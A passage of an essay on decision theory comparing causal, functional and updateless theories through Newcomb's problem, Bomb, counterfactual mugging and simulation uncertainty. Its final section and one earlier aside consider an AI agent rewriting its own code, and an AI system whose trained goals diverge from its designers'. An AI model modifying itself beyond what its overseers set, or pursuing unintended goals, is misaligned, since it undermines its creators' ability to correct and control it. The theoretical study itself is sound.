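The example therefore doesn't weaken the case for q, because q one-boxes only if its prior makes that the best policy. It does weaken the argument that one-boxing is rational because one-boxers get rich. One reader objected that Newcomb-like situations are common, since people often offer trust to those they judge trustworthy, while vengeful demons are rare. Schwarz replied that this may be true if people care only about money, but that they also care about their integrity, their reputation and one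 another.

A creator can also ignore problems that the AI will never meet, whereas an account of ideal rationality can't, as Barnett notes in *What decision theory provides the best procedure for identifying the best action*. A creator can reasonably disregard an event with a probability of 10⁻²⁴, but the critic is asking about the agent that has just read the note.

Even a CDT creator has reason to build a one-boxer if the predictor will examine the finished agent, but the agent is looking back at a forecast made long ago, so it has to believe that its present act makes some non-causal difference. *Critiques of FDT Often Stem From Confusion About Newcomblike Problems*, an essay from August 2025, explains this idea with a calculator. Someone who predicts that the calculator will answer 76 to 34 + 42 depends on the addition function, just as the calculator does. Likewise, the agent and its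 predictor both depend on the agent's decision procedure. MacAskill doubts that there is any fact about which processes compute the same function. He imagines a foreign calculator that puts a minus sign in front of every positive answer and leaves it off every negative one. Nothing in the machine itself determines whether it is computing the negative of each sum or its makers use the sign to mean "positive".

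### How the agent came to face the choice

Demski answered MacAskill in the comments on *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*. By his standard, the best agent is the one whose policy is optimal ex ante. In Bomb, the prior includes the predictor's error rate, and the odds are a trillion trillion to one that an agent that would take Left does better than one that would take Right. Demski compares objecting to the one case where the Left-taker does worse to losing a bet at excellent odds and then complaining that the bet no longer looks rational.

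MacAskill tested the standard with a choice between two sandwiches. Someone's prior is that they prefer avocado, but after tasting both they know they prefer hummus. He argued that they should choose avocado if they go by their prior, which he considered absurd. Demski replied that, judged by that same prior, the policy "choose whichever I turn out to like" is better than "always choose avocado", so an updateless agent would choose hummus.

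That reply succeeds, but the comparison with the gambler is weaker, because a gambler who has lost can no longer avoid the loss, while the agent in front of the bomb still can. Demski answers that a decision problem must come with a definite way of putting agents into it, which he calls the construction. We should then judge an agent by how well it does across all the situations the construction might produce, and in Bomb the agent nearly always faces an empty box.

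In *Coherent Care*, Demski develops this view by contrasting a decision problem with what he calls a decision-point, which consists only of an agent's beliefs at one moment and the actions open to it. Someone who thinks of decision theory as advice starts from a decision-point and recommends an action, while someone who thinks of it as design puts a decision procedure into a problem, as a creator does, and sees what results.

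Demski adds that the problem should be calibrated, meaning that what the agent believes should match what actually happens to agents with its procedure. His example of a failure is the smoking lesion problem, in which a lesion causes both cancer and a tendency to smoke, while smoking itself is harmless. An agent that knows it follows CDT expects to smoke whether or not it has the lesion, so it can't also believe that its smoking is a sign of cancer. This agent therefore can't face the problem as described, and Demski thinks it unfair to criticise a procedure for what it would do in a problem it can't be in. The philosopher David Lewis resisted requirements of this kind because he wanted a decision theory to advise even agents who are somewhat wrong about themselves.

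If the predictor in Bomb is perfect, an agent that takes the left box never finds a bomb, so calibration protects it completely. With MacAskill's error rate, the agent can find one. Demski then has to rely on the average over all cases, which the critic has already declined to use.

Another of his arguments starts from what an agent is. A chinchilla's teeth suit the grass it eats, and its heart pumps the blood it needs. Its parts and decisions count as belonging to one agent because they serve shared purposes, so good advice shouldn't set some of those decisions against others. In counterfactual mugging, refusing saves the agent money if the coin lands one way but loses it far more if the coin lands the other way. If both outcomes matter to the agent, it defeats its own purposes by refusing.

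Demski allows, though, that the agent may not care about both outcomes. It might want money only in the real world, in which case it learns something about what it cares about when it learns how the coin landed. Refusing to pay then conflicts with nothing else it wants. He offers this part tentatively, but it identifies the disagreement well. His argument gives an agent a reason to pay if it still cares about the outcome that didn't happen, but doesn't show that it ought to care. Policy substitution settles the matter by construction, because V continues to count both outcomes.

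He also concedes two points to those who favour updating. First, a stricter form of calibration would allow predictors to imagine only agents who know that they might be imaginary, and problems of that kind suit agents that update. Second, an updateless procedure must come with its own prior. This is a minor requirement if the agent already has one, as AIXI does. For other agents, Demski regards what their prior is, including which mathematical truths it should contain, as a central unsolved question.

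### Giving the agent a reason of its own

Schwarz suggests that an engineer change the agent's goals and leave its decision theory as it is. If Donald is so proud that he would rather bring the blackmailer down with him than give in, refusing is the best act according to CDT, and a blackmailer who knows this won't blackmail him. Schwarz does the same with a prisoner's dilemma between a woman and her clone. Both get one year in prison if they stay silent and five if they confess. If only one confesses, she goes free and the other gets ten. A woman who cares about her clone's sentence as much as her own adds the two together. The total is two years if both stay silent and ten in every other case, so silence is at least as good as confessing whatever the clone does.

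Schwarz would build a CDT agent that cares about others. It would still take both boxes in Newcomb's problem, but he thinks that situation practically never arises in worlds like ours. The method could be extended to counterfactual mugging. If the agent disliked refusing the predictor more than it disliked losing $100, it would have a straightforward reason to pay. But its creator would have to find the right likes and dislikes for every situation, whereas q finds the policy from a single utility function.

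Tyrrell McAllister proposes a way of regarding an updateless agent as if it already had a goal like this. *UDT agents as deontologists* starts from a puzzle: it is easy to understand why a builder would want the agent to pay, but hard to imagine what the agent itself could be thinking. McAllister describes three possibilities:

- The agent treats all possible worlds as equally real and acts in all of them at once.
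- It believes that only one world is actual but goes on caring about the others.
- It cares only about the actual world, and there only about whether its act is right, where "right" means that the act scores highest on a fixed standard its builders gave it.

McAllister favours the last reading, on which the updateless agent is an extreme deontologist, someone who judges acts by rules and not by their results. The probabilities in the agent's standard no longer express what it believes. It knows how the coin landed, attaches no value to the world where it would have won, and is satisfied because it did the right thing. McAllister concludes that nobody can truly mug such an agent, because a true mugging would require it to give up utility, and it gets all its utility from acting as the standard requires.

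One reader objected that any possible agent could be described this way, since every program does whatever it does and we can always call that "right" by its own standards. Another imagined an agent that always takes the first option it is offered but is pleased when it gets $1,000,000. That agent's way of choosing has nothing to do with what pleases it, so the reader concluded that the way an updateless agent chooses doesn't show what satisfies it either. McAllister replied that the reading is only a stance people take to make sense of the agent, not a claim about how the agent works.

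It is harmless as a stance, but it can't settle whether paying is rational. If acting on the built-in standard counts as the agent's whole good, q is rational whatever standard it has, even one that a careless creator got wrong. Donald's pride is different because it is a preference about what happens to the blackmailer, and he could have and act on that preference without a built-in table of right acts.

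### Plans, dispositions and commitments never made

Philosophers had argued for acting on a policy long before anyone applied the idea to programs. *Binding and Its Consequences* (Meacham 2010) lists the theories of Edward McClennen and David Gauthier among the alternatives to standard decision theory, and discusses a case that shows their appeal. Satan cuts an apple into infinitely many pieces, each half the size of the last, and offers them to Eve one at a time, faster and faster, so that the offers end after two minutes. The whole apple is worth 1 to her. If she takes infinitely many pieces, she is expelled from Eden, a loss of 10. Each piece makes her slightly better off whatever she does about the others, so if she follows CDT or EDT, she takes them all and ends up with a total of −9.

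McClennen's answer to problems like this is resolute choice. A resolute agent carries out a plan because it adopted that plan earlier, even if a fresh choice would favour something else. Eve could plan to take ten pieces and stop, which would bring her 1,023/1,024 of the apple's value. She needs no outside force to hold her to this, but she must have made the plan beforehand. In counterfactual mugging, the agent first hears of the game after the coin has landed, so it has made no plan. An agent running q has adopted no plan either; its creator made the relevant choice by writing V.

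Gauthier's constrained maximisation is a disposition to cooperate with those one expects to cooperate in return, even when one could gain by cheating them. A straightforward maximiser takes whichever act is best at the time. Suppose a population is half constrained and half straightforward maximisers, and they play the prisoner's dilemma used earlier, in which players get 2 each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect. When two constrained maximisers meet, they recognise each other and cooperate with probability a. When a straightforward maximiser meets a constrained one, it deceives the other with probability b, getting 3 and leaving the other with 0. In all other cases, both players defect. A constrained maximiser then expects 1 + a/2 − b/2 and a straightforward one expects 1 + b, so the constrained maximiser does better if a is more than three times b. If a is 0.9 and b is 0.1, the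 constrained maximiser expects 1.4 and the straightforward one 1.1.

Gauthier held that if a disposition is rational to have, the acts that express it are rational too. Under MacAskill's global CDT, a disposition can be rational to have even when acts that express it are irrational. Schwarz thinks FDT closely resembles the view in Gauthier's *Morals by Agreement*, and complained that the FDT paper didn't mention it.

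Cohesive decision theory, which Meacham considers, comes closest to policy substitution. Under this theory, an agent should act as it would have wanted, given its initial beliefs, to bind itself to act, whether or not it ever had the chance to bind itself. In counterfactual mugging, the agent would have wanted to bind itself to pay, so it pays. This is what q does if its prior and utility function are the agent's own.

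Defenders of standard decision theory have another way to explain Eve's loss. Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne argued in 2004 that it shows only how useful it would be for Eve to be able to bind herself. If she could do so at each offer, she could commit to taking a finite number of pieces while still following CDT. Meacham draws from this the general principle that a bad result doesn't count against a theory if it arises only for agents who can't bind themselves. He rejects the principle. If it were true, the money that CDT agents lose in counterfactual mugging wouldn't count against CDT. The agent would be rational to refuse to pay, and merely unlucky that it couldn't commit itself in advance.

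All these theories appeal to the agent's own interests, which can differ from its creator's. Suppose a company builds an agent that cares only about its own budget. In counterfactual mugging, the $100 would come out of that budget, but the $10,000 would go to another part of the company. The company values both sums, so a policy of paying has an expected value of $4,950 to the company. Its expected value to the agent is −$50, even before the toss.

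| View | What the agent acts on | What this agent does |
|---|---|---|
| Resolute choice | A plan it adopted earlier for its own ends | Refuses, since it would never have adopted a plan to pay |
| Constrained maximisation | A disposition that benefits it | Refuses, since being disposed to pay only costs it money |
| Cohesive decision theory | The commitment it would have wanted to make | Refuses, since it would not have wanted to commit to paying |
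| Obeying the creator | The policy that is best for the creator | Pays |

If this agent has a reason to pay, the reason must come from somewhere else, such as a promise to the company or a wish to serve it. The problem doesn't arise in q, because the program's only goals are the creator's. It could arise for a person following an employer's policy, or for an AI system whose training gave it goals its designers didn't intend.

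Even an agent that owes its existence to a policy may have no present reason to follow it. Schwarz imagines a man who knows that having children would make him miserable. He has reason to believe that his father faced the same choice and followed FDT, and he would rather exist in misery than not exist. Under FDT, he has children, because if FDT recommended against it, he would probably never have been born. The program q would avoid this result if its creator updates as most people do. The creator knows that the agent will exist, so V gives no weight to the possibility that it won't.

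### Whether the agent might be the simulation

An agent that updates could still arrive at the creator's policy if it can't tell whether it is the real agent or a simulation that the predictor is running. Suppose it gives each possibility a probability of one half in Newcomb's problem. Cooper and colleagues calculate that by CDT, taking one box is then better by

0.5 × $1,000,000 − 0.5 × $1,000 = $499,500

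The same reasoning could lead a CDT creator to build a one-boxer after an early scan. It would give the agent an ordinary causal reason that even Schwarz and MacAskill could accept for following the policy.

The probability of being the simulation is less obvious when the predictor is imperfect. A predictor that is right 75% of the time might toss a coin, simulate the agent on tails, and fill the box at random on heads. The agent then chooses once on heads and twice on tails. "Halfers" keep the probability of tails at one half and split it evenly between the two occasions, so the agent assigns a probability of 1/4 to being the simulation. "Thirders" treat the three possible occasions as equally likely, so the probability is 1/3. Taking one box is better by $249,250 on the halfer view and by about $332,667 on the thirder view.

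Both views favour taking one box here, but thirding agrees better with the ex ante optimal policy. Beforehand, a policy of taking one box is worth $499,000 more than a policy of taking both. The gain a thirder expects from taking one box is this amount divided by 1.5, the average number of times the agent chooses, so the two amounts always have the same sign. Halfing can give the wrong answer when the predictor is very weak. If the predictor is right between 50.05% and about 50.1% of the time, taking one box is the better policy, but a halfer takes both.

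Cooper and colleagues ask how far this approach extends. In their problems, other parts of the environment respond to the agent's probabilities in ways that no simple simulation may reproduce. They use a generalised form of thirding, and reach these results:

- If the response can be written as a certain kind of polynomial, some set of simulations reproduces it exactly, and every ex ante optimal policy is one that CDT permits.
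- If the response is continuous, meaning that it has no sudden jumps, a series of simulation models can approximate it, with CDT policies that get closer and closer to the ex ante optimal ones.
- If the response is also smooth enough to have a slope everywhere, there is a way to assign the agent's beliefs about where it is, without modelling any simulations, under which CDT permits every ex ante optimal policy.

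Dorothea and her twin Theodora, the bank robbers from the earlier example, fall under the first result. Dorothea can suppose that each time Theodora wakes, she runs three simulations of Dorothea. Then, with probability 5/6, Theodora does what most of the simulations do, and otherwise she does the opposite. Theodora wakes twice and so runs six simulations, which means Dorothea gives a probability of only 1/7 to being the real Dorothea.

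Causal decision theory permits Dorothea to follow her best policy but doesn't require it. It also permits her to defect every time, which is worth less to her. If all her simulations defect, a single one that cooperated would be outvoted, so she has no causal reason to switch to cooperating.

Bomb also has two stable answers if the simulated agent sees a bomb and the agent cares what happens to the real agent.

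| The agent's policy on seeing a bomb | Probability that an agent seeing a bomb is real | Best act by CDT |
|---|---|---|
| Take Left | About 1 in 10²⁴ | Take Left |
| Take Right | About one half | Take Right |

An agent that would take Left almost never finds a real bomb, so when it sees one, it should be nearly certain that it is the simulation. Taking Right would then cause the predictor to place a bomb in front of the real agent, which would take Left and burn. An agent that would take Right finds a real bomb nearly every time, so taking Left is equally likely to save $100 or be fatal. Uncertainty about being a simulation can therefore justify keeping either policy, but it doesn't lead an agent that would take Right to switch to taking Left.

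Cooper and colleagues also identify cases their methods can't handle. The environment's response can jump, as when a predictor fills the box only if the agent's probability of taking one box is at least one half. In some problems with such jumps, no reasonable beliefs about being a simulation make CDT agree with the best policy. The approach can also fail if the actions of those who respond to the agent are correlated in ways their policies don't explain.

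The argument needs two further assumptions about the agent. First, the agent must think it could be whatever the predictor used to make the forecast, which is plausible for an exact simulation but much less so for a scan of its DNA. Cooper and colleagues suggest, as one possible view, that an agent should identify with anything it is sure will act as it does. Second, the agent must care about money that someone else will receive, since a simulation never gets to spend the $1,000,000. An agent with its creator's goals easily meets this condition, because the creator gets the money whether the agent is the real one or the simulation. Having someone else's goals therefore makes the policy easier to justify in this case.

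### Whether the agent would rewrite itself

If q came to regard its policy as a mistake, it would probably change its own code when it could. Demski and colleagues study when an agent has no motive to modify itself. They treat an agent as a series of moments and say that an earlier moment trusts a later one if the earlier would not prefer to modify the later. They regard this as a test of rationality, because a decision theory that recommends switching to another is in some sense inconsistent. CDT fails the test in Newcomb's problem.

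Their first theorem covers the version of UDT that selects a whole policy, which is how q works. For every policy that involves self-modification, they define an effective policy that produces the same outward behaviour without self-modification. If the original policy has a robot rewire itself with a soldering iron, the effective policy has the robot only pretend to, and then act as the rewired robot would have. They assume that two policies with the same effective behaviour have the same expected utility. So no self-modifying policy can be strictly better than every policy without self-modification, because its effective version is just as good.

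They don't find this result very satisfying. The agent makes a single choice that covers everything it will ever do, so it never has to trust a later self whose decisions it can't foresee. But real agents have to work out some decisions as they arise.

The older version of UDT, which chooses one action at a time, is more realistic in this respect, but it can fail to coordinate with itself, as Dai's numbered copies did. Demski and colleagues describe an agent that presses a red or a green button, forgets doing so, learns that this is its second turn, and presses again. It gets $10 for pressing green both times, $5 for pressing red both times, and nothing otherwise. If it gives probability g to pressing green on the other turn, pressing green is worth an average of 10g dollars and pressing red 5(1 − g), so it presses red whenever g is below 1/3. An agent like this has a motive to become one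 that selects whole policies.

They can prove that the agent has no motive to modify itself if they assume that whenever a policy is at least as good as the agent's own, each of that policy's actions also looks at least as good when the agent considers it separately. They call this a "bold and unjustifiable assumption", since the agent then trusts itself only because the theorem assumes that the agent's decisions fit together.

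The assumption about effective behaviour can also fail. If searching for the best policy has a downside, as in the umbrella example, q has a reason to run the search once and replace itself with the resulting lookup table. It would keep its policy, which is all the creator needs, but not its design. In a world where agents are punished for staying as they are, it would have a reason to give up more than its design.

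Losing the toss gives q no motive to change, since V still assigns the policy of paying a value of $4,950. An agent that also wanted to keep its $100 would have a motive to change, so a creator who can't rule out such wants can't rely on these theorems. Stability also gives the critic no reason to think that paying is rational, since a lookup table that never considers rewriting itself is stable whatever its entries are. And someone who accepts global CDT can deny that a sound theory must recommend its own adoption, because on that view the best agent to build may be one that acts wrongly.
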